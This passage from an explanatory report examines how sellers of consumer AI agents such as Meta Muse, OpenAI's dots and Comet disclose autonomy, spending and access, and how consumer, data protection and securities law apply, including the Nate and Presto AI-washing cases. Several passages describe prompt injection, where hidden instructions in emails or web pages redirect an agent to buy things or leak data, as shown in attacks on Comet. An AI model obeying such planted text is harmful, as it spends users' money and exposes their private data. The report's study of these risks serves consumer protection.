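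Another gap concerns Meta's own access. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* cites a WIRED report that Meta acknowledges it could technically reach the computer on which a user's Muse runs, although company policy forbids it. On its launch page, Meta promised a later version encrypted so that "not even Meta can access it". A careful reader could infer that Meta can access the current version, but a disclosure should say so directly.

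OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* tells users that a dot has its own computer, makes progress between conversations and stops when they pause it. In ChatGPT generally, OpenAI separates connecting an account from deciding when ChatGPT can read from it or act through it. Users can also set "Custom Rules" for a dot, and OpenAI adds a separate check before the dot acts. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Plus subscribers in the US can make purchases inside ChatGPT through a feature called Wallet, and that these purchases require their approval.

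Website logins are harder to divide into permissions. A user can connect an email account for reading only, but an ordinary shop login gives access to both her order history and the checkout. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for businesses, warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take. Hiding the password from the agent doesn't limit what it can do in the account. With the password manager 1Password, the dot's model never receives the password, and Muse also uses passwords without seeing them, but either agent can still use the account. A buyer would want to know whether Wallet's approval rule also covers a shop where the dot is already signed in and that has her card saved.

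According to OpenAI's introduction to dots, users choose what a dot can do on its own. A buyer also needs to know what the dot will do if she never makes that choice. A dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory, so things she told a chatbot long before she had an agent may influence what the agent does. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices that a television its user bought has become $300 cheaper and starts a refund request once she approves. The shop might offer store credit instead, and it's unclear from the example who would accept or refuse it. OpenAI is more direct about prompt injection and, according to Xcelcor, acknowledges that instructions hidden in a web page could still get past its defences.

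Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent from the AI company Perplexity, gave users much less information. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues rated it at autonomy levels 4 to 5, the highest in their Index. Comet carried out a user's request without the approval steps that ChatGPT Agent had for sensitive operations such as checkout, and the user could not easily steer it until it finished. The researchers found no safety evaluation of the agent, no outside testing and no documented containment beyond defences against prompt injection.

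Security researchers had meanwhile found several ways to attack Comet through prompt injection, including one that extracted data from connected services, the harm Willison described. Perplexity had published research on reducing prompt injection, but no results for Comet itself. The Index relied on public documents, so Comet may have had precautions that Perplexity never described, and Perplexity may have changed the product since. A buyer choosing a browser at the time would also have had difficulty finding out what precautions Comet had.

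### How much developers publish

The AI Agent Index is the broadest survey of these disclosures. Its 2025 edition covers 12 chat products, five browser or device agents and 13 business platforms, as they stood on 31 December 2025. From 95 candidates, it includes only general-purpose products that the public could use without programming and that either attracted wide interest or came from a prominent developer.

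Seven authors filled in 45 fields for each agent, using public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with companies. They did not test how the agents behaved. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded, and four sent substantive comments.

The researchers found no information for 17% of the fields overall (227 of 1,350), and for 56% of the fields on safety, evaluation and social impact (135 of 240). Developers were much more willing to describe what their products could do.

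| Information available to the public | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Detailed traces of the agent's actions | 10 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 at most |
| A safety report on the agent itself, known as a system card | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

The Index's researchers assigned the autonomy grades themselves, based on the five user roles that Feng and colleagues proposed. Chat assistants mostly fell between levels 1 and 3, and browser agents at level 4 or 5. Approval steps also varied by product type. Four browser agents asked for approval only before high-risk steps such as logins and payments, while three programming tools required confirmation before editing files or running commands.

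More autonomous products did not reliably come with more safety information. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* counts 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, and four of them had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. Safety information was missing from 60% of the relevant fields for browser agents and 44% for chat products. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields. Manus, which makes a general-purpose agent, and Moonshot AI each had information in one.

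A company may have run the tests without publishing the results, and the figures predate Muse and Dots. Still, the products in the Index come mainly from large or well-known companies that have the staff to write such documents, so a shortage of money probably doesn't explain most of the gaps.

Better scores on the Index would not necessarily help a shopper, either. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Agent covers subjects including made-up answers, fairness, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons. Specialists need all of that, but someone about to connect her inbox to the agent mainly wants to know when it will ask before paying for something.

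### A disclosure for the invented assistant

The invented assistant needs a few more details before its seller can describe it fully. Suppose that it works when the app is closed, stores past orders until the user deletes them, and keeps a log of everything it reads and does. Suppose also that the seller doesn't train models on users' mail or pass that mail to other companies' agents. The seller could then show a buyer these 120 or so words before she connects anything:

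> This assistant acts for you, even when the app is closed. It reads your whole inbox and every new email, including messages from your bank or doctor. It sends an email only after you approve it. It buys items under £50 with your saved card without asking you, and there is no limit on the total. A hidden instruction in an email or web page could make it buy something or reveal what it has read. You can return some purchases, but you cannot unsend an email. It remembers past orders until you delete them. We do not use your mail to train AI or share it with other companies' agents. "Activity" lists everything it has read and done. "Pause" stops it.

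A marketing department would most like to remove the sentence about hidden instructions, but only that sentence explains to the buyer how the permissions combine. A statement that there is no spending limit should appear beside the £50 rule, because buyers could mistake the rule alone for a cap. The disclosure should use the word "never" only if software outside the model enforces the approval step.

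At this length the seller has to omit some useful facts, including how often the assistant orders the wrong thing and who pays when it does. If the seller added them, fewer people would probably finish reading the disclosure.

An app store may have room for only one line, such as "Reads your email, asks before sending, and buys items under £50 without asking." A shopper could use that line to compare two products. It is far better than "AI-powered assistant", from which a shopper learns only that the product uses AI. A full settings page can give more detail, but it makes products harder to compare.

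| Subject | What the one-line label omits | What a full settings page adds |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | It reads old and new mail, continuously | A list of connected accounts, with a way to disconnect each |
| Spending | There is no limit on the total | The card it uses and the current approval threshold |
| Hidden instructions | An outsider's text could change what it does | Possibly nothing, because no single switch controls this risk |
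| Memory and training | What it keeps, and whether the seller trains on it | Each stored item, with a way to delete it |
| Record | The user can check what it did | The log itself, with dates and amounts |

A settings page gives users control and detail, but they usually see it only after buying the product, and the relevant facts may be several screens apart. Xcelcor advises users to check the cloud browser settings, the password settings and the training setting before approving a dot's login. Each covers something different, so a user who opens only one could miss what the others allow.

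More detail can also make an agent's limits harder to see. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, written for businesses, lists the places an agent's data can come from, including attached files, memory, connected apps and schedules. It adds that what the agent can reach in practice depends on the permissions in each source system, the scope of each app, the connectors an administrator has enabled and the way the agent signs in. A company's security team can work through that list, but a person setting up an agent on her phone is unlikely to. A short statement of what the agent can reach would serve her better.

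The short statement has to change when the settings do. OpenAI's workspace agents need human approval by default for actions that change data, but whoever builds an agent can change this default. If the invented assistant's user switches off approval for replies, "It never sends an email until you approve it" becomes false. The seller could avoid this by generating the text from her current settings and showing her the new sentence, "It sends emails without asking you", before the change takes effect.

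## When consumer law requires a company to disclose autonomy

No general consumer law in the United States, the UK or the EU specifically requires sellers to disclose how autonomous an AI agent is. The seller of the invented inbox-and-shopping assistant must still disclose it, because all three prohibit misleading consumers, and leaving out information can mislead them. How much of the 120-word disclosure the law already requires depends on how old, general tests apply to this new kind of product, which courts have had little chance to decide.

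### Tests for misleading consumers

A seller makes a misleading omission by leaving out, hiding or unclearly presenting material information, which is information likely to affect a consumer's decision. This almost certainly includes whether the assistant spends money without asking, but not the programming language it is written in. It is less clear whether its error rate and the danger of prompt injection are material.

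In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. Under a 1983 policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces Section 5, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does. The FTC doesn't have to show that the seller meant to deceive anyone. It presumes that express claims and information about cost are material. A false claim that a shopping assistant "always asks before it buys" would probably be presumed material on both grounds.

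The FTC judges a claim by the overall impression it gives, so a true sentence can still be deceptive, as "Never sends email without your approval" might be for the assistant. US law is more lenient towards complete silence. In a 1984 case about International Harvester tractors, whose hot fuel could spurt out when the driver loosened the fuel cap, the FTC distinguished half-truths from "pure omissions", in which the seller says nothing on the subject and the circumstances give its silence no particular meaning. It decided that a pure omission was not deceptive but could be unfair. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that the FTC's chair sees no need yet for new laws on agents. These tests are therefore likely to remain the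 main federal ones for some time.

In the UK, section 226 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (DMCC Act) covers false information and deceptive presentation, and section 227 covers misleading omissions. According to the CMA's summary, section 227 applies when a trader omits material information or provides it in an unclear, untimely or obscure way. *Consumer deep dive*, a guide by the law firm Linklaters, gives the example of putting the information where consumers are unlikely to see it. A seller breaks either section only if the practice is likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" that they would not have taken otherwise.

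Section 230 requires a seller to include a product's main characteristics in an "invitation to purchase", which is roughly a page or advertisement that gives the product's characteristics and price. Omitting them is unlawful whatever the effect on consumers' decisions (see the CMA's guidance on the Act, *Unfair commercial practices*).

Much of the UK wording comes from the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Article 6 covers false information about matters such as a product's main characteristics, and accurate information that a trader presents deceptively. Article 7 covers cases where a trader omits or hides material information that the average consumer needs, in context, to make an informed decision, or gives it unclearly, ambiguously or too late. Authorities must allow for the medium's limits of space and time, and for any steps the trader took to provide the information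 elsewhere. An app store listing therefore gets more allowance than the trader's own set-up screens, where the trader decides how much space to use.

The UK and EU tests can be hard to apply to some of a user's most important choices, because she makes them after buying the product. A transactional decision includes whether to buy something, on what terms, whether to keep it, and whether to exercise a contractual right. It less obviously includes connecting an inbox or switching off an approval step. The EU's Court of Justice has read the term broadly. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), it included the decision to enter a shop, because that is directly related to buying. The European Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive goes further and includes continuing to use an online service, for example by scrolling through a feed. By that reasoning, giving an agent access to an inbox should count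 too, but this seems untested. The question matters less under the US test, because materiality covers consumers' conduct as well as their purchases.

### How UK regulators apply the law to agents

UK regulators have been the most explicit about what these general rules mean for agents, though most of the detail is in guidance. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (9 March 2026) is mainly for businesses whose agents deal with customers. Under the guidance, a business is responsible for what its agent does just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company supplied the agent. The business should tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions, and should not overstate what the AI can do.

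The example closest to a personal agent is a service that finds the cheapest deals for its customers. The CMA wants it to disclose prominently how much of the market it has looked at, what data it has searched and any limitations in the results. But that agent only recommends deals, and the guidance doesn't cover when an agent should ask before spending its user's money. The CMA had listed no revisions by June, and in November it was still referring businesses to the March text.

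The guidance explains the legislation but isn't legally binding itself. The CMA's reading still carries more weight than ordinary advice because, since April 2025, the CMA has been able to decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The company can then appeal to a court. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) notes that these powers apply to an AI agent's conduct just as they do to a person's. According to Cochrane's *Direct consumer enforcement* (2026), the CMA had opened 20 investigations by mid-October and had imposed fines of over £11.8 million since April.

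On 30 October the four regulators in the DRCF issued a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026). The statement describes how existing legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents and how the regulators will work together as more people use these agents. It does not add to the law. The DRCF sent a follow-up letter to ministers on 16 November (DRCF, 2026).

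Meta launched Muse in the UK on 24 November. *CMA statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (CMA, 2026), published the same day, sets out what the CMA expects of companies that sell agents to consumers. The CMA wants suppliers to present an agent in a way that matches how it works in practice. They should make people aware of the agent's risks and limitations at sign-up and, once people are using it, explain what could follow from letting it see more of their data or do more on its own. The CMA also expects people to be able to control the agent easily and to know what effect each choice will have.

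| What the CMA expects a supplier to explain | What this would mean for the invented assistant |
|---|---|
| Risks and limitations, at sign-up | It may order the wrong item, and a hidden instruction in an email could redirect it |
| The effect of different levels of access | Connecting the inbox lets it read messages from her bank and her doctor |
| The effect of different levels of autonomy | Switching off approval for replies lets it send mail that she has not read |
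| How to make choices | Where to change the £50 threshold, and that it applies to each item |
| Who is responsible if something goes wrong | Who pays for the wrong cartridge, in terms that match the advertising |

The statement gives regulatory backing to much of the disclosure proposed for the assistant, including the awkward sentence about hidden instructions. Under the statement, the timing of a disclosure also matters, since a warning at sign-up may mean little to someone who switches off an approval step six months later.

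Not everything the CMA says suppliers must do has equally firm legal support. The duties to avoid misleading consumers and to use fair terms are in legislation. The CMA also says suppliers must let consumers easily control what an assistant accesses and how autonomous it is, but the DMCC Act contains no such rule for agents. The CMA probably relies on the general duties to treat people fairly and act with professional diligence. A supplier whose product had only on and off settings, and which fully explained both, could reasonably argue that it had complied with the law.

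The CMA had been talking to Meta for several weeks before the launch, and Meta changed its terms to make them fairer to consumers. The CMA did not publish the changes in its statement or declare Muse compliant. It said discussions were continuing and that it would closely review how Muse is presented and how it works. The CMA and the ICO, the data protection regulator, also advised consumers to look for the settings that control when an agent needs approval, consider starting with the most limited mode, and check whether a permission is for one task or ongoing.

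On the same day, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, regulated firms should show that they understand how autonomous their systems are, what risks the systems create and which controls they need. If a customer's agent contacts them, they should work out what consents are in place and what the agent is allowed to do. The FCA also expects AI providers to give clear and consistent disclaimers about the limits of the financial information and advice their models generate. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*, also reported a warning that firms must communicate transparently.

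Binding rules support these expectations for firms that the FCA authorises. The Consumer Duty requires these firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm and to give customers the information they need. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) explains that for an agent this includes establishing how consumers authorise transactions and whether they understand how much authority they have delegated. In separate advice, the FCA tells consumers that they might approve each transaction or let the agent act within limits they have set. The invented assistant can work either way. Within a week, the FCA had also outlined good and poor practice and said that agents need clear limits (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*).

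The Consumer Duty doesn't bind a technology company that needs no authorisation. Whether the assistant's seller needs it depends on what the product does, and Albu reports that a company can't avoid the requirement by calling itself a technology provider. Recommending a shop's credit plan might be credit broking. Paying for ink with a saved card is less clear, and could depend on whether the seller handles the payment or only fills in the shop's form. The user is unlikely to know whether the seller needs authorisation. The FCA's *The Mills Review* found that around 26% of people trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, although few were aware that formal routes to recourse would not apply. The lack of formal recourse is therefore a good candidate for material information in its own right.

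### Laws that require an AI notice

Another group of laws requires an AI notice, a statement that a person is dealing with AI. Legislators wrote these laws mainly for cases where someone might mistake a machine for a human.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI by the time the interaction begins. The duty doesn't apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. It has applied since 2 August 2026, and the EU's delays don't affect it. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed to give AI generators already on the market until 2 December to mark their output in a machine-readable form, which Article 50 also requires, and to postpone most duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. A product that answers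 email and buys ink is unlikely to be high-risk.

California's bot law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone in the state about its artificial identity. The ban applies only if the aim is to deceive that person about the content of a communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. An operator that clearly discloses the bot is not liable. Utah's 2024 law, narrowed in 2025, requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to say so when a customer clearly asks. Members of regulated professions must disclose it without being asked in high-risk interactions, such as those involving health data or financial advice.

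| Law | What the assistant's buyer would learn | What a landlord who gets an email from it would learn |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Probably nothing, since she knows she bought an AI product | Possibly that AI wrote it, if the assistant sends mail by itself |
| California's bot law | Nothing, unless the seller's own sales bot poses as a person | Probably nothing, because the email isn't meant to deceive him into a sale |
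| Utah's AI disclosure law | That the seller's customer service uses AI, if she asks | Nothing, because his tenant is not a business dealing with a customer |

None of these laws requires the seller to state which accounts the assistant reads or how much it can spend. A company could comply with all three by writing "You are chatting with AI" at the top of the screen. The notice might falsely reassure people, because they have seen the same words above chatbots that could only reply.

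AI notices are more useful to the people an agent contacts. A landlord, for example, may want to know whether his tenant has read the email in which her AI assistant agrees to a rent increase. Article 50 of the EU AI Act leaves open whether he must be given a notice, and the answer could depend on a setting he can't see. He is arguably corresponding with the tenant if she approves each draft, because the assistant is then only a writing tool, but he is much more clearly interacting with an AI system if she has switched approval off.

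### What data protection law adds

Data protection law requires companies to disclose more about access. When a company collects personal data from someone, Article 13 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires it to state its purposes, its legal basis, who will receive the data, and how long it will keep the data or how it will decide that period. The UK has kept a version of this rule. For the invented assistant, the notice would have to cover its memory of past orders and any company that supplies the model. A stated purpose such as "to help you with everyday tasks" would probably be too vague for a product that reads a whole inbox.

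Health information has extra protection. A company generally needs a special ground to process it, which for a consumer product will often be explicit consent. The user's consent would then be valid only if the seller had first told her that the assistant reads letters from her doctor. She may be more likely to notice this in a consent request than in a privacy policy, since she has to respond to the request.

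Article 14 of the GDPR covers the friend who writes to her about an illness. It applies when a company obtains someone's data from somebody else, and normally requires the company to inform that person within a month. An exception applies where this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but the company must still take protective steps, such as publishing the information. A seller could hardly write to everyone who had ever emailed its customers, so it would probably rely on this exception. The user herself is exempt from the GDPR while she acts for purely personal purposes, but the company that supplies the assistant is not. Hodge (2026) reports in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* that the regulator has warned companies that they remain responsible for protecting personal data when their AI acts autonomously.

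These rules cover authority much less, and come closest to it in their treatment of automated decisions. If a company makes a decision about someone solely by automated means, and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, the GDPR requires the company to give that person meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that the company must intelligibly explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that handing over a formula is not enough. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the British version to apply to decisions made without "meaningful human involvement". Companies must let people get information about such a decision, contest it and have a person intervene.

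The standard examples are the automatic rejection of a credit or job application. A £32 ink order is harder to classify. It commits the user to a contract, which is a legal effect, but the assistant is choosing a product for her, and these rules are mainly about decisions that judge a person. A lawyer could argue either side. The case for applying the rules would be stronger if the assistant cancelled her home insurance. Even then, she would be entitled to an explanation of how it makes such decisions, which is different from a warning that it can make them without asking.

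### Silence about purchases

Suppose the product page describes the assistant as "help with your inbox and your shopping" but doesn't mention that it buys items under £50 without asking.

If an assistant's product page doesn't say that it buys without approval, that is probably a misleading omission in the UK and the EU. The fact concerns the buyer's money, and the average consumer has little reason to guess it. *Agentic AI and consumers* notes that most consumer AI has so far supported decisions and left the action to the user, so people used to those products could easily expect the same here. If the page also gives the assistant's price, section 230 may apply. The CMA would then not need to show any effect on buyers' decisions, but it would still have to show that buying without approval is a main characteristic of the product.

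The seller's best defence would be that a set-up screen explains the £50 rule before the user saves her card. That might be early enough to inform her decision to save the card, but it comes after her decision to buy. If she has already paid for a year's subscription and can't get a refund, the explanation probably comes too late.

In the United States, the FTC would have to decide whether this was a half-truth or a pure omission. A deception claim is plausible because "help with your shopping" does suggest that the user stays in charge. An unfairness claim may be safer, and it has a close precedent. In 2014 the FTC alleged that Apple had failed to tell parents that entering a password for one in-app purchase also opened a 15-minute window in which their children could buy more without further approval. Apple settled and agreed to refund at least $32.5 million. As with the assistant, the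 approval covered more spending than the customer realised. But because Apple settled, a court could still take a different view. The cases also differ in that the parents had not wanted their children's purchases, whereas the assistant's user did ask for ink.

It is less certain that the other omitted facts are material. The absence of a total limit probably is, because it is close to price information. The risk of prompt injection is more doubtful. The seller could argue that people already know every product connected to the internet has security risks. The CMA could answer that people don't expect an email from a stranger to make their assistant buy something, and in its Muse statement it expects suppliers to explain risks at sign-up. The frequency of successful attacks would probably matter too. It is also unclear whether a seller can omit an error rate it has never measured. The CMA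 expects suppliers to understand the risks of their products, so ignorance is unlikely to be a good excuse, but no rule specifies what they must measure or how.

### A disclosure buried in the terms

Suppose the product page stays the same, but clause 14 of the terms reads, "the service may complete transactions on the user's behalf below the applicable threshold".

This helps the seller very little, because both section 227 and Article 7 treat hidden or unclear information much like missing information, and "applicable threshold" gives no figure. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair the average consumer's decisions. That weakens any defence that depends on careful reading, such as the argument that a reasonably observant consumer would have read the clause.

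The FTC took a similar position in 2009 with the retailer Sears, which had paid people $10 to install software that it said would track their "online browsing". The software also collected the contents of shopping baskets, online bank statements and prescription records. Sears disclosed this only deep in a long licence agreement. The FTC alleged that the disclosure was inadequate, and Sears settled. Because the case concerned the data a product collects, it supports the argument that a company must prominently disclose what an agent can access. The same reasoning should apply to an agent's power to spend money.

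The clause might also fail as a contract term. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, an unfair term does not bind a consumer. Terms that define the main subject of the contract are exempt from the fairness test only if they are transparent and prominent, which clause 14 is not. If another clause made the user pay for every mistaken purchase, a court could refuse to enforce it. Cochrane reports that the CMA recently updated its guidance on unfair terms. The Muse statement adds that terms should contain no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

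It is harder to say how prominent a disclosure has to be. Neither the CMA nor the FTC has set a word count or a screen position, and each would judge the whole presentation. The one-line label proposed earlier for app stores is accurate and easy to see, but it does not mention that the product has no overall spending cap. In an app store, the seller could point to the limited space and to a fuller statement one tap away. The seller would have more trouble justifying the omission on its own website.

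How prominent a disclosure must be also depends on whom the seller is addressing. In some circumstances, UK and EU law allow an authority to judge a practice by its effect on the average member of a vulnerable group. If the seller promoted the assistant to people who struggle to manage their own affairs, a label that was adequate for most buyers might not be enough.

### An update that turns suggestions into purchases

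The last case is the hardest. Suppose the assistant originally only suggested purchases, and its buyers knew this. An overnight update then lets it place orders under £50. The new feature is on by default, and the release notes include a line about "smarter shopping".

If the product page still says that the assistant "suggests" purchases, it is now false, and new buyers have a straightforward complaint. Existing users' position is different because the description was true when they bought the product. The UK and EU tests require a transactional decision that the seller's silence affected. A subscriber meets this requirement because she might have cancelled. It is harder to show for someone using a free product, although deciding to keep using it may be enough on the Commission's broad reading. The CMA's view that people need the right information at the right time suggests that it would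 expect a clear warning before the change. A seller could avoid most of this argument by keeping the new power off until the user read an explanation and turned it on.

EU contract law is more specific. Under the Digital Content Directive of 2019, a company that changes a digital product beyond what is needed to keep it working as promised must have a valid reason stated in the contract, make the change at no extra cost and inform the consumer clearly. Describing a new ability to make purchases as "smarter shopping" would not be clear. If the change harms the consumer's use of the product in more than a minor way, she must also get advance notice and can usually end the contract within 30 days. These rules cover many "free" products for which people provide personal data. The seller would argue that a new feature improves the product, but a user who never wanted software to spend her money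 would disagree, and the directive doesn't specify whose view prevails.

British law gives existing users less protection. The Consumer Rights Act allows a trader to add features to digital content as long as it still matches its original description. If an assistant was described as one that "suggests purchases" and can now also make them, it arguably no longer matches that description, but the seller could argue that it still suggests purchases and that buying is an added feature. These rules generally apply only to digital content that people pay for, and it is uncertain whether an agent that runs on the seller's own computers counts as digital content or as a service.

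The FCA is more direct about changes to products. Business Quarter reports that a company may have to reassess whether it needs authorisation when it extends a product that at first only presented information. For a firm within the FCA's remit, the update would be a reason to review what customers have agreed to. This still wouldn't apply to the ink unless paying for it was a regulated activity.

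In the United States, the FTC could hold a seller to its original promises about a product. In 2004 it acted against Gateway Learning, which sold the reading course *Hooked on Phonics*, for changing its privacy policy and applying the new version to data it had already collected. In 2024, FTC staff warned that AI companies could break the law by quietly changing their terms to use customers' data in new ways. Both the case and the warning concerned data. It seems reasonable to apply the same principle when a company says its product will only suggest actions and later changes it to take them, but the FTC would have to persuade a court that describing a feature amounts to a promise not to change it.

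The EU may answer some of these questions in its planned Digital Fairness Act. The European Commission held a consultation in 2025 on subjects including manipulative design, unfair personalisation and hard-to-cancel subscriptions. In its work programme, it scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The Parliament and the Council must agree any text before it becomes law, and companies would then normally get time to adapt. Until the act applies, an EU authority that objected to the overnight update would have to rely on the 2005 and 2019 directives.

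## Enforcement against false claims of autonomy

Regulators have more experience with sellers who exaggerate their AI than with sellers who keep quiet about it. AI-washing means making false or unsupported claims that a product uses AI, or that its AI does more than it does. The term comes from "greenwashing", as the law firm Perkins Coie notes in *FTC Files New "AI Washing" Case*. The best-documented cases about autonomy are American. The FTC has brought some on behalf of customers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, has brought others on behalf of investors.

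### Three kinds of false claim

Some sellers don't have the AI they advertise. In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, after finding they had made false claims about their use of AI. Delphia paid a penalty of $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026). Other sellers have some AI, but people do the work they advertise as the AI's. Still others sell AI that acts by itself but fails at the job.

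Claims about the invented inbox-and-shopping assistant could be false in any of these ways. Its "AI" replies might be fixed templates, office staff might place the ink orders, or a real agent might keep buying the wrong cartridge. A buyer would soon notice the wrong cartridge but might never find out about the office staff, so an authority needs different evidence for each kind of false claim. Customers can testify that a product failed, but it usually takes internal records to show that staff did the work.

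### What a seller must be able to prove

Substantiation is the evidence a seller must hold before making a factual claim about a product. Under FTC policy, an objective claim implies that the seller had a reasonable basis for it when making it. A seller who writes that "tests show" something must have those tests. How much evidence is reasonable depends on factors the FTC set out in a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn remedy, including the type of claim, the consequences if it is false and the cost of testing it.

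The FTC can challenge a claim by proving that it is false or by arguing that the seller had no reasonable basis for it. Under the second approach, the seller has to produce the evidence it relied on, and the FTC has to show that this evidence is inadequate. A seller with no evidence can therefore lose even if the claim is true. In the EU, Article 12 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lets a court or authority demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the trader can't supply enough.

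In April 2025 the FTC alleged that Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, advertised the tool as 98% accurate when independent testing put its accuracy on general text at 53%. Workado had trained the underlying model only for academic writing. The final order, issued in August 2025, required no payment but barred Workado from making such claims without competent and reliable evidence.

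The SEC has to prove that a statement was false or misleading and would have mattered to a reasonable investor. For the most serious civil fraud charge, it must also prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or misleading, or was reckless about whether it was. For a lesser charge, carelessness is enough. Criminal prosecutors must prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt.

No authority has specified what evidence would support claims about a personal AI agent, but the general standard suggests something like this for the invented assistant:

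| Claim | Evidence the seller would need | Evidence that would be too weak |
|---|---|---|
| "Buys by itself" | Logs of orders that neither the user nor the seller's staff helped to complete | A test purchase that arrives |
| "Never sends email without your approval" | Software outside the model that blocks sending, and logs with no exceptions | An instruction telling the model to wait |
| "Completes 95% of orders without help" | A count of all orders that includes help from anyone | A count that leaves out failed orders or hidden staff |
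| "Saves you five hours a week" | Timed comparisons of people working with and without it | A survey asking users how much time they think they saved |

The survey in the last row is a known problem. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, reports that the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body has criticised productivity claims that rest on users' perceptions instead of measurable data, and demonstrations that imply performance the AI can't consistently deliver. Fleischaker advises companies to keep test records from the time they make a claim, since evidence gathered after a regulator writes to them comes too late.

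### Nate and the hidden call centre

Nate, a New York start-up, offered a shopping app that resembled the buying half of the invented assistant. When a user found a pair of trainers on a shop's website and tapped once, the app was supposed to choose the size, enter the billing and delivery details and confirm the order. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, described it in a presentation to an investor as "the first non-human executive assistant that can buy anything, anywhere". In February 2020 an employee of that investor asked how often a human had to get involved. Saniger replied that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time for Nate's target customers and the sites they used most.

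The SEC alleges that contract workers, mainly in the Philippines, were placing virtually all of Nate's orders by hand. In June 2021, the month Nate closed a funding round of about $34 million, an employee confirmed to Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (2025), alleges that Nate had acquired AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, but never got it to complete purchases consistently. In autumn 2021, simple bots began to handle a significant share of orders, but only on websites for which Nate had specifically trained them.

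Before one investor put money in, its employee made a test purchase, which went through. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations, and gave staff a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses so that they could complete those people's orders quickly. A shopper who tested the app would have been no more able than the investor to tell whether software or a person had completed the order. Nate's internal dashboard showed automation rates, but prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted access to it and told people that the figures were a trade secret.

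The SEC sued Saniger in April 2025 under the main anti-fraud provisions of US securities law. It asked the court to take back his gains, impose a penalty and bar him from running a public company. Prosecutors charged him with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. He pleaded not guilty in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). In June 2026 Quinn Emanuel described both cases as still in their early stages, with a conference in the criminal case set for 5 November. It called this the first case over AI disclosures to head for trial instead of settling, so the allegations may be tested in court.

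Investors put more than $42 million into Nate and, the SEC alleges, lost almost all of it, while Saniger sold about $3 million of his own shares. Neither case treats the app's users as victims, though workers who completed checkouts by hand would presumably have seen what customers were buying and where they lived. Customers might have decided not to use the app if they had known this.

### Presto and the meaning of "non-intervention"

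Presto Automation sold restaurants Presto Voice, a system that took spoken orders at the drive-through. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, it told investors that the product eliminated human order taking. The SEC found that people had entered every order handled by the first version of Presto's own technology (*In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc*, 2025). Software turned the customer's words into text, a worker in a country such as the Philippines or India read the text and entered the order, and the software then confirmed it aloud. A more advanced version, which Presto began to test in June 2023, could complete some orders alone, but people still entered about 70% of all orders it handled.

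Presto also reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%. These rates counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so an order entered entirely by an overseas worker could still count as having no intervention. In January 2023 one executive objected that Presto was quoting 95% accuracy to investors "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work".

A company selling personal agents could claim that its product "completes 95% of tasks without intervention" when it means only without the user's intervention, and its own staff repaired the failures. A disclosed rate is useful only if the company specifies whose interventions it counts.

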